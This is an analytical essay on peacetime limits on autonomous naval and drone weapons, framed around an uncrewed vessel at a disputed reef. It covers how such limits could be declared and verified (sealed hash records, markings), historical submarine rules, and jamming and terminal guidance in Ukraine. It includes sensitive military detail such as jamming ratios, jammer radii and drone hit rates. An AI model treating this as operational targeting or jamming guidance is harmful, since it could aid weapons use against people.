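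If the uncrewed vessel fired on the cutter, that shot might itself make the law of armed conflict apply, and lawyers could then ask whether the vessel had chosen a lawful target and taken precautions. Whether the vessel's owner had any right to use force at all would be a question for the UN Charter. The UN General Assembly has recognised part of this problem in a resolution that lists a lower threshold for conflict and the escalation of conflict among the concerns about autonomous weapons.

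Negotiators could fill much of the gap with the categories they already have. An instrument could set the permitted number of autonomous engagements at zero until a hostilities trigger is met, with an exception for shooting down incoming missiles and drones. After that, the existing caps on area, duration and targets would apply. Russia and Türkiye would probably object to this as a new restriction, and Israel's argument against importing other law would also apply. A group of states could still adopt the rule among themselves, as others did with landmines. At the reef, the rule would keep the vessel's gun locked against the cutter, even on a short patrol of a small area.

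## How a limit could be declared, observed and kept credible

A locked gun on the reef vessel reassures the cutter's captain only if the captain has heard of the rule that keeps it locked and has some reason to believe the vessel's owner will follow it. The owner therefore has to announce the limit, give rivals some way to check it, and stand to lose something by breaking it.

### Forms of declaration

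A government can announce a limit by itself, match another government's announcement, join a non-binding code or sign a treaty.

| Form | Speed | How binding | How easy to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral statement | Days | Politically only | Very easy, even in secret |
| Parallel statements | Weeks or months | Politically, and each side's restraint depends on the other's | Easy, but the rival will probably follow |
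| Political code | Months or years | Politically, with more states watching | Easy, but leaving is usually public |
| Treaty | Years | Legally | Harder, since most treaties require notice |

A government can declare a limit without anyone else's consent, but it can also replace a published standard in secret, as the American drone strike rules show. The declaration would be more reassuring if it included a promise to announce any change in advance. Parallel declarations suit a territorial dispute because two claimants can promise the same restraint without signing a document that describes the waters as disputed.

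*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) points out that non-binding measures don't need approval from the US Congress, and that governments can revoke them to protest a rival's behaviour. That makes them fragile in a crisis, though some survive. For example, during its invasion of Ukraine, Russia continued to share information about missile launches with the United States under a Cold War arrangement.

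A treaty is much slower, especially for the United States, where two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) gives the example of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999 after a debate partly about whether anyone could verify compliance. The United States has still not ratified it.

GIGA, a German research institute, argues that voluntary declarations on autonomous weapons are not enough without treaty obligations and verification. Lamberth and Scharre find in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that legal status has made little difference to whether past limits worked. They cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. That evidence comes from wartime, but it suggests that governments should not wait for a treaty before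 declaring a limit.

### Observing a setting that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders cannot see whether a boat's gun is in an autonomous mode. Arms inspectors have solved similar problems with physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they measured neutrons to distinguish banned Soviet SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors have no comparable measurement for distinguishing two settings of one program. Even if they examined and approved the software, the owner could upload a different version after the inspectors left.

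Rules on outward behaviour, like those in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, avoid this problem. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that such rules for autonomous vessels could include signals that an armed craft must give before it escalates. A captain can see whether a boat kept its distance and gave the signal. But an owner could program its boats to follow the rules for years and change the program just before an attack. A captain may also mistake an innocent manoeuvre, such as a swerve around a fishing net, for a breach.

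Each craft could also show its level of autonomy with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. CNAS compares this to a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. Markings are weaker evidence than visible missiles, because any boat can display a light that means "a person is in control". An owner might display it falsely to get close to a ship, or falsely signal autonomy to frighten ships away. An outsider could also imitate a radio signal.

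Honest markings could mislead too. A captain might take "autonomous" to mean that software controls the gun when the software only steers the boat. CNAS notes that even operators have misunderstood their own automated systems, and warns that a signal that others trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal.

It is easier to check that a craft carries no weapon. Altmann lists bomb bays, attachment points under the wings and machine guns as features inspectors can look for. He thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, but considers it unrealistic because around 40 countries already have armed drones. A rule for one small area would let them keep those drones elsewhere. Several Cold War treaties also covered more than the real concern, limiting whole classes of missile because outsiders could see a missile more easily than the type of warhead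 inside it. An owner could still hide a weapon inside the hull or fit one after an inspection, and an observer might mistake a sensor-launching tube for a missile launcher.

### Logs and sealed records

A craft could also record what it does. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on monitoring AI hardware, describes logs that the owner keeps and opens only after an incident, like an airliner's black box. Whoever controls a computer can forge its logs, according to *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023), which proposes sealing entries with a security chip so that later changes are detectable. An owner could still feed the log false information, and battle damage could leave a gap that looks like a deletion.

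The most developed proposal comes from two physicists, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They wanted to verify a complete ban on autonomous weapons, but their method could also support a narrower limit. It works like this:

1. When an operator orders a shot, the control station records the commands, what the operator saw, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. Electronic keys identify the operator and the responsible commander.
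2. A computer converts the record into a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, stores the hash and the time of the order.
4. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fires. Immediately afterwards, the control station sends it the hash and time of the order.
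5. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes. The owner keeps the records.
6. If another state questions a shot, the owner hands over the record and the inspectors check it against the hash. The order must have come before the shot.

The hash proves only that nobody changed the record after sealing it. A state could still seal a fabricated video, tell an operator to press the button whenever the software recommends it, or leave the glass box off an undeclared weapon. Altmann acknowledges that cheating still needs systematic study. He suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

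The scheme could also make a human decision look autonomous. The control station sends the hash after the shot, so jamming at that moment would prevent the weapon from receiving it. Investigators would then have to rely on the control station's own record.

Altmann expects owners to release wartime records only months later, when they are no longer useful to an enemy. That would be too late after a peacetime shooting, because the other government may decide within days whether to retaliate. In peacetime, the owner would have less combat information to protect and could release the record sooner. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes even before a treaty exists. The intermediary could also check some records at random, so that no government has to make an accusation. Random checks matter because states can be reluctant to demand an inspection. According to *Verifying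 International Agreements on AI* (2025), nobody has ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for inspecting a suspected violator.

The same method could seal a record of every change in a weapon's mode. The reef vessel's owner could then use the record to support a claim that the gun stayed locked until a particular order was given, but only to the extent that others trusted the sensors and clocks that produced it.

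### How much a clean record proves

A rival might decide to trust the boats after many encounters without a breach. By the statistical rule of three, after *n* independent encounters without a breach, the 95 per cent upper bound on the breach rate is about 3/*n*. If the chance of a breach in each encounter is *p*, the chance of *n* clean encounters in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

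After 30 clean encounters, a rival can therefore exclude only breach rates above about 10 per cent. It would need 300 to exclude rates above 1 per cent, and 30,000 to exclude rates above 1 in 10,000. At 100 encounters a year, reaching 30,000 would take 300 years.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. A software update could make the earlier encounters irrelevant, and the rival learns little from calm patrols about what a boat will do when a crisis begins or its link fails. The rival can also count only the breaches it sees. If a boat ran in a forbidden autonomous mode during all 30 encounters but never fired, the rival could miss every breach.

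### The transparency trade-off

Closer inspection can make an agreement harder to reach. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating risky without revealing so much that the inspecting state gains a military advantage. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no workable deal is possible.

They give Iraq under Saddam Hussein as an example. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow the government. The inspections then failed to convince the world that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered only the construction of the largest warships, which governments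 could monitor through spying.

Their model gives a condition for a deal that works without inspections:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

- λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- *S* is what the two states together gain from the deal, compared with what they would get after it collapsed.
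- *G* is how much better off the cheater would be if newly armed than if caught and punished.
- *k* is the cost of the attempt.
- δ is the weight that the states give to the next period compared with the present one.

The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. In an invented example, δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, *S* = 8 and *G* = 15. If an attempt takes 0.5 off the cheater's payoff, the deal holds as long as the rival has at least about a 2 per cent chance of detecting it. If an attempt takes nothing off the payoff, the necessary chance rises to about 10 per cent.

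Software makes cheating cheaper and harder to detect, and both effects make a limit harder to sustain. The model assumes that the rival learns at once when an attempt succeeds, but a hidden firing mode could stay secret until the weapon fired in that mode.

Inspecting a weapon's software can also reveal how to defeat it, whereas counting tanks does not. To check when a drone boat will fire, inspectors may have to learn what it recognises as a target and how it responds to a threat, which would help their own navy deceive it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says that arms control works best when the controlled technology is easy for inspectors to distinguish and is not integrated with other systems. An autonomous firing mode is usually hard to distinguish and closely integrated with the rest of the weapon.

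Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would alert inspectors whenever the software changed, but a routine update on the eve of a conflict could then look like cheating. They also suggest building the permitted functions into hardware that software cannot alter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a related idea, which it calls speculative. It notes that a state could stop such verification at any moment, and that checking the installation might reveal too much about the rest of the weapon. Sealed records expose less, because inspectors normally see only hashes.

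An agreement can also survive without inspections. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and called this a fragile political choice. But Gubrud and Altmann note that states have regularly respected some unverified bans, such as the ban on blinding lasers. Those bans are easier to keep because the weapons offer little military advantage. Autonomous fire could offer a much greater advantage in a war, though less of one on a peacetime patrol.

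### Self-enforcing rules

A rule is most reliable when a state would harm itself by breaking it. CNAS cites the ban on refusing to take prisoners as an example. An army that kills surrendering soldiers gives the remaining enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the end.

A rule that protects unarmed survey boats from seizure could work in a similar way. If an owner hid a gun on one boat, rivals would have reason to treat all of that owner's survey boats as armed. A promise that a boat will not fire first is harder to keep if rivals exploit it to capture one boat after another. The owner then gains by breaking the promise, or at least by making rivals think the owner might break it.

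### The submarine rules

The prize rules for attacking merchant ships are an example of a limit that put those who followed it at a disadvantage. They allowed a warship to sink an enemy merchant ship only after stopping and searching it and making sure its crew was safe. A submarine had to surface to do this, and it had no room for prisoners and no sailors to spare for a captured ship. 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* explains that Britain made compliance even more dangerous by arming merchant ships and flying neutral flags. Britain also sent out Q-ships, which looked like ordinary merchant ships but carried hidden guns.

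*Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (1914-1918-online, 2016) describes how Germany abandoned the prize rules and returned to them more than once. In February 1915 Germany announced that its submarines would sink ships around Britain without warning. The sinking of the *Lusitania* killed 1,198 people, including 128 Americans, and a second sinking killed three more Americans. The United States then threatened to break off relations, after which Germany forbade attacks on passenger liners and applied the prize rules in the North Sea. It began another campaign in March 1916, but ordered the navy to follow the rules again in April after the United States threatened war.

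By 1917, German naval leaders had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month for six months would defeat Britain before American troops could make a difference. Germany lifted its restrictions on submarine warfare on 1 February, and the United States declared war on 6 April. Fear of American intervention had restrained Germany only while its leaders thought the intervention could change the outcome.

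Governments restored the rules after the war. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 applied them expressly to submarines, and in 1935 Germany offered to follow them whatever other countries did. In a British parliamentary debate that year, the MP Aneurin Bevan asked whether a nation close to defeat would obey the rules if breaking them could bring victory. The minister replied that such doubts would mean "a policy of despair" (Hansard, 1935). A protocol of November 1936 opened the rules to more countries, and more than a dozen had accepted them by the end of 1937, according to the UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*.

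Germany dropped the rules in stages after war began in 1939. The United States, which was bound by the 1930 treaty, abandoned them within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan* quotes the order of 7 December 1941 to carry out "Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare". The US Naval War College had recommended the policy that March, while the country was still at peace.

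A peacetime limit on autonomous weapons is easier to keep because it does not have to survive a war and because an uncrewed boat that holds fire puts no crew of its own at risk. But a government that expects war within days may see the same advantage in breaking the limit early that Germany saw in 1917. Deception could also destroy trust in a rule for unarmed boats, much as Q-ships made it dangerous to approach a merchant ship.

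### Conditions for success

Lamberth and Scharre expect limits on military AI to succeed when a weapon's perceived harm, including its effect on stability, outweighs its military value. States also need a clear rule, the ability to follow it and a way to verify that others do. An agreement that needs fewer states is more likely to succeed. The table applies these conditions to three limits.

| Condition | Place: only unarmed uncrewed craft in a small zone | Political condition: no autonomous fire before hostilities | Mode: automatic fire only at incoming missiles |
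|---|---|---|---|
| Little military value lost | Yes, if the zone is small | Yes in peacetime, but not in a surprise attack | Mostly, because missile defence continues |
| Clear rule | Yes, once both sides accept the map | No, unless they agree what starts hostilities | Partly, because software can mistake an aircraft for a missile |
| Ability to comply | Mostly, though a boat may drift across the line | Yes, if the weapon stays locked by default | Mostly, though false tracks can cause a breach |
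| Ability to verify | Partly, by watching positions and visible weapons | Poor before a shot, better afterwards with sealed records | Poor before a shot, better afterwards with sealed records |
| Few states needed | The claimants, and preferably other navies nearby | Two rivals can start | Two rivals can start |

The limit by place works best, mainly because rivals can see more of what it forbids. The other two limits depend more on each government's own interest in keeping control of its weapons, and they would benefit most from sealed records.

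According to Lamberth and Scharre's history, complete bans have usually held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. All three limits are partial rules of this kind. However, the United States and the Soviet Union managed some very complicated treaties, partly because only two countries had to agree and the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime. Limits between two rivals before a war would share some of those advantages.

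Militaries give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it. Altmann warned in 2024 that the opportunity for a preventive ban might pass within a few years.

Accidents could undo even a limit that both sides want. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities until German aircraft hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. An armed boat that drifts into a forbidden zone could set off a similar exchange of violations. To prevent this, two governments could agree that after a suspected breach, each has 24 hours to withdraw its boat and explain what happened before the other suspends its own restraint.

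## Jamming and other military objections

Armed forces have practical reasons to resist limits on autonomous weapons, even limits that a rival could verify. The most important is jamming, which uses radio noise to cut the link between an uncrewed system and its operators. If a person must approve each shot, an enemy who jams the link also stops the weapon from firing.

Rival forces have the most reason to jam each other in the areas they are contesting, so a rule that requires a person to approve every shot would fail where the weapon is most needed. CNAS expects China and the United States to attack each other's communications in a war, and concludes that their uncrewed systems will need some autonomy to fight effectively. It predicts that self-imposed limits on lethal autonomy "probably will be swept aside" in large-scale combat. Türkiye expressed a similar view in Geneva in September 2026,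 saying that references to human control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

Ukrainian soldiers have lost drones to jamming. According to Euromaidan Press, Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi's unit moved to the southern town of Huliaipole in January 2023. Within two weeks, three of its small drones were lost or disabled, and a larger one crashed after Russian forces jammed it. "Drones were often lost during the very first flight," Shutyi wrote of later fighting near Bakhmut.

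### What loss of link does to a drone

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives commands. Loss of link is a break in this communication. Jamming can cause it, and so can a hill between the drone and the operator. Some drones then drift off course or crash, while others hold their height and heading or fly home. If jamming also blocks satellite navigation, the drone may not find its way home.

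The last few hundred metres are usually the hardest, because the drone is far from its operator and close to any jammer that protects the target. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the antennas are similar, the strength of the jamming relative to the operator's commands is

*J*/*S* = (*P*ⱼ/*P*ₒ) × (*d*ₒ/*d*ⱼ)²

where *P*ⱼ and *P*ₒ are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and *d*ⱼ and *d*ₒ are their distances from the drone. If the operator is 10 kilometres away and the jammer is 250 metres away, the jammer can match the operator's signal with 1/1,600 of the power. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency improve the operator's chances.

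Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through this final approach. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks on to it. A small computer aboard the drone then tracks the target between images and steers towards it, so the drone no longer needs the radio link. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that one such module costs $50 to $100. It also reports that the software can typically lock on from about a kilometre away, while portable Russian jammers protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover the kilometre in 50 seconds, so the pilot would have chosen the target less than a minute before impact.

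### Hit rates in Ukraine

According to CSIS, terminal guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At 15 per cent, a unit needs nearly seven drones on average for each hit, while at 75 per cent it needs fewer than two.

These figures come from interviews, some of them with companies that sell the software, rather than from controlled tests. CSIS summarises the improvement as three- to fourfold, but the ranges it reports work out to between 3.5 and eight times. Highly skilled pilots benefit less. Ukrainian operators said that such pilots already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so terminal guidance would make them at most about 2.7 times as successful. Some of the improvement is unrelated to jamming, because the software also compensates for poor piloting, moving targets and video delays of two to three seconds.

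Other evidence supports this but does not establish the figures. Defense One relays a claim by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, that its module makes a hit four times as likely. UK Defence Journal's *New paper warns NATO against replacing firepower with drones* quotes the British analyst Justin Bronk as saying that "only a small fraction" of Ukraine's drones reach their targets, partly because of jamming and air defences. Even if terminal guidance only doubled the hit rate, a commander short of drones and pilots would have a strong reason to use it.

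Ukraine has adopted terminal guidance quickly. In 2024, it began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the number it built that year. Breaking Defense reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes terminal guidance as widespread by July 2026, including on drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front. Axe argues that it has largely solved the jamming problem, but the growing use of drones controlled by cable suggests that many units still want a link that an enemy cannot jam.

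### Cables and satellites

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable that carries its commands and video, so a person can keep control until impact despite jamming. But the cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly, according to Ifri (2026), a French research institute. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres, though some crews fly much further. Maksym Buhel, who commands a Ukrainian drone battalion, told the newspaper that fibre optics were "critically important right now" and that there were not nearly enough of them.

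In January 2026, a Ukrainian military analyst estimated that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the front. By September, they made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so the two figures do not show how much the share changed across the whole front. Supply also limits the use of these drones. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* reported in May that the price of a 50-kilometre spool of fibre had risen from around $300 to $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled drone could cost as little as $350.

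Russia was the first to adopt fibre-optic drones on a large scale. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* attributes this to the success of Ukrainian jamming, which also led Russia to use radios that are harder to jam. The Atlantic Council says fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. Human control can therefore remain effective under heavy jamming, at least over a few tens of kilometres.

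A cable would not suit a boat that patrols for weeks, but a satellite link might. Ifri describes Starlink as a key means of controlling Ukraine's naval drones. Together with missiles and aircraft, those drones have disabled or destroyed about a third of Russia's pre-war Black Sea Fleet. Their success is strong evidence that links do not always fail in contested waters, although China might be better than Russia at disrupting satellites.

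A supplier can also cut the link. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, which reduced Russia's ability to hit distant supply lines, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. A navy that wants to keep people in control needs more than one kind of link.

### Three things a weapon can do without its operator

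The strength of the jamming objection depends on what the weapon does after it loses contact.

| Behaviour after loss of link | Who chose the target | Case for allowing it in war | Case for allowing it before a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish an attack | A person, usually moments earlier | Strong | Limited to a weapon already in flight |
| Search for new targets of an approved type | Software | Weaker, and dependent on the surroundings | Very weak |
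| Return or hold fire | No new target | Safe, but may lose the mission | Strong |

Once an operator of Russia's cheap Molniya drone has locked on to a target, the drone can finish the attack even if the signal disappears, by following the target's contrast and movement (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). The software does not recognise types of object, so it could follow the wrong vehicle if the lock slipped. But a person has looked at this particular target and decided to attack it, and little time remains for circumstances to change.

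Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system as long as a person selects the target. The chair in Geneva similarly distinguished between a group of targets that people have identified and a category of targets from which the system chooses. The jamming objection is therefore strongest against a rule requiring a live link until impact, which most proposals do not contain.

Russia's V2U drone appears to search for targets on its own. Bondar reports that the examples Ukraine intercepted in mid-2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no means of communicating with an operator. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, and says it has caused civilian casualties. Much of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in exposing Russian abuses, but the missing modem is hard to explain if an operator was flying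 the drone.

Jamming is a weaker justification for autonomous search because nobody has checked the target. The last human decision may also be much older by the time of the strike. At an assumed speed of 60 kilometres per hour, a drone would take an hour to fly 60 kilometres, and its owner could not call it back if a ceasefire began during the flight. Autonomous search is easiest to justify in wartime, against mobile targets beyond the range of a reliable link and in an area with few civilians, such as open sea that merchant ships have left.

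In war, a weapon that returns or holds fire may leave soldiers without support, but a peacetime patrol can usually go home and try again the next day. The jamming objection therefore has little bearing on limits that apply only before hostilities.

Shoker and colleagues observed in 2024 that reported uses of autonomous weapons in Ukraine did not seem to provoke more escalation than remotely piloted drones. Some might take this as evidence that the danger is exaggerated even in war. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, so we cannot tell from their experience how a government at peace would react if a machine killed its sailors.

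### Cheating

Another objection is that limits put states that obey them at a disadvantage to those that cheat. CNAS lists "deceptive or selective compliance" among the problems with past agreements, and Shoker and colleagues note that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. A surprise attacker would need to cheat only briefly. Because it knows when the war will start, it could unlock its weapons a minute beforehand, while the defender's stayed locked.

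The best reply is that a state gains little from a secret firing mode until it uses that mode. An attacker also needs autonomy less than a defender does in the first minutes of an attack, because it can choose when the jamming starts and use remotely controlled weapons before then. The honest state can keep autonomous software installed and tested, so its main disadvantage is the time needed to unlock that software.

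This does not remove the danger of false accusations. CNAS warns that in a crisis, a government could treat a perceived violation as a reason to escalate. That risk also favors limits whose violations others can see.

### Taiwan and the first shot

The need for readiness is a stronger objection, especially for a place like Taiwan that might face a sudden invasion. CNAS describes Chinese doctrine as focused on surprise attacks to seize control of the air and information. China's missiles would be most effective against aircraft on the ground, ships in port and still-staffed command centres. A smaller navy that fires first "may make itself the larger one in a matter of minutes". If Taiwan's drones needed an order from one of those command centres before they could fire autonomously, the order might never arrive.

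How much this matters depends on the weapon. Missiles can arrive within minutes, so short-range missile defences should already be in automatic mode. An invasion fleet is much slower. At 15 knots, it would take more than four and a half hours to cross the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest point, which is about 130 kilometres wide. This could give commanders time to unlock anti-ship weapons, if the commanders survived the first missiles and could still communicate with the weapons.

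Taiwan could improve those odds by giving the authority to officers at several dispersed sites and connecting those sites to coastal launchers by buried cable. It would also need to hide or disperse its drones, because a missile can destroy a drone boat at its pier whether or not the boat's gun is locked.

Giving more officers the authority would make a mistaken order more likely, and these measures could still fail if the attack cut off every authorised officer. Taiwan would therefore have good reason to reject a limit covering its own beaches and nearby waters. It could more safely accept one around a distant reef, where losing a patrol boat would not threaten Taiwan's survival.

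### Jamming a weapon on purpose

If an uncrewed boat's gun locks when its communications link fails, a rival can jam the link and tow the boat away. The rival might also jam the link just to see how the boat reacts. CNAS calls this "stimulative intelligence", provoking an uncrewed system to learn how its owner has programmed or trained it to respond.

A rival can use jamming to take the owner's boat if the gun can't fire without a link, but letting the gun become autonomous when the link fails would be worse in peacetime. The rival could then choose when software took over. It could jam the boat as a fishing vessel approached and film the result, and the owner might be responsible for the deaths of fishermen.

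Repeated seizures would still make the policy hard to sustain. The owner could switch to cheaper unarmed boats or add a second communications link, and neither requires letting software decide whether to start a fight.

### Training and changing modes

Militaries also argue that forces must train as they will fight. Crews that spend years approving every shot may supervise an autonomous weapon badly when war begins. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support this concern, because those crews had learned to trust a system whose weaknesses they did not understand.

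Under a limit on autonomous fire in contested areas, a navy could still practise with it on a range at home. CSIS reports that operators can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Learning when to distrust them probably takes much longer, but crews don't need to learn this near a rival's ships, where the rival could study the software's behaviour.

A locked weapon can even help with training. During ordinary patrols, the boat's software could record what it would have fired at, and officers could review those choices. This would show how often the software mistakes fishing boats for threats in the waters where the boat might have to fight, without putting anyone at risk.

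Changing modes also takes time. The technical step can be very quick. Pilots using The Fourth Law's module, for example, hand over control with a single switch. But getting permission and making sure the crew understands the new mode can take much longer. For weapons that attack ships, a government can shorten the delay by deciding beforehand who may unlock them and practising the procedure.

Some armed forces already accept a small delay for the sake of control. VGI-9, a drone targeting system that Ukraine uses widely, requires a PIN code before take-off on each mission so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function. Entering the code does not slow the attack itself. A navy could require a code before any patrol on which its weapons may fire autonomously.

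### Which limits survive at the reef

Suppose the uncrewed vessel at the disputed reef loses its link in peacetime. A guided missile that its operator had just fired in self-defence could continue towards the target the operator chose. The vessel's gun should stop, even if the operator had already opened fire, because the cutter might turn away and the vessel's owner would then have no right to keep shooting. The vessel should not look for another target. It can steer itself home, and the owner can send it back once the link works.

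Jamming is therefore not a sufficient reason to reject a peacetime ban on autonomous searches for targets, a rule that locks the gun when the link fails, or an unarmed-only zone around the reef. The zone also answers much of the objection about cheating, because the other claimant can look for weapons. The drawback of these rules is that the owner may lose some boats.

Other rules do not withstand these objections. Requiring a live link until impact would make many drones ineffective in war, and requiring a person to approve every interception would endanger the crews of nearby warships. A lock that only one distant headquarters could release would be too likely to fail if the confrontation at the reef turned into a war. The vessel's owner should instead let a few designated commanders release the lock, including one on a crewed ship close enough to reach the vessel through the jamming.
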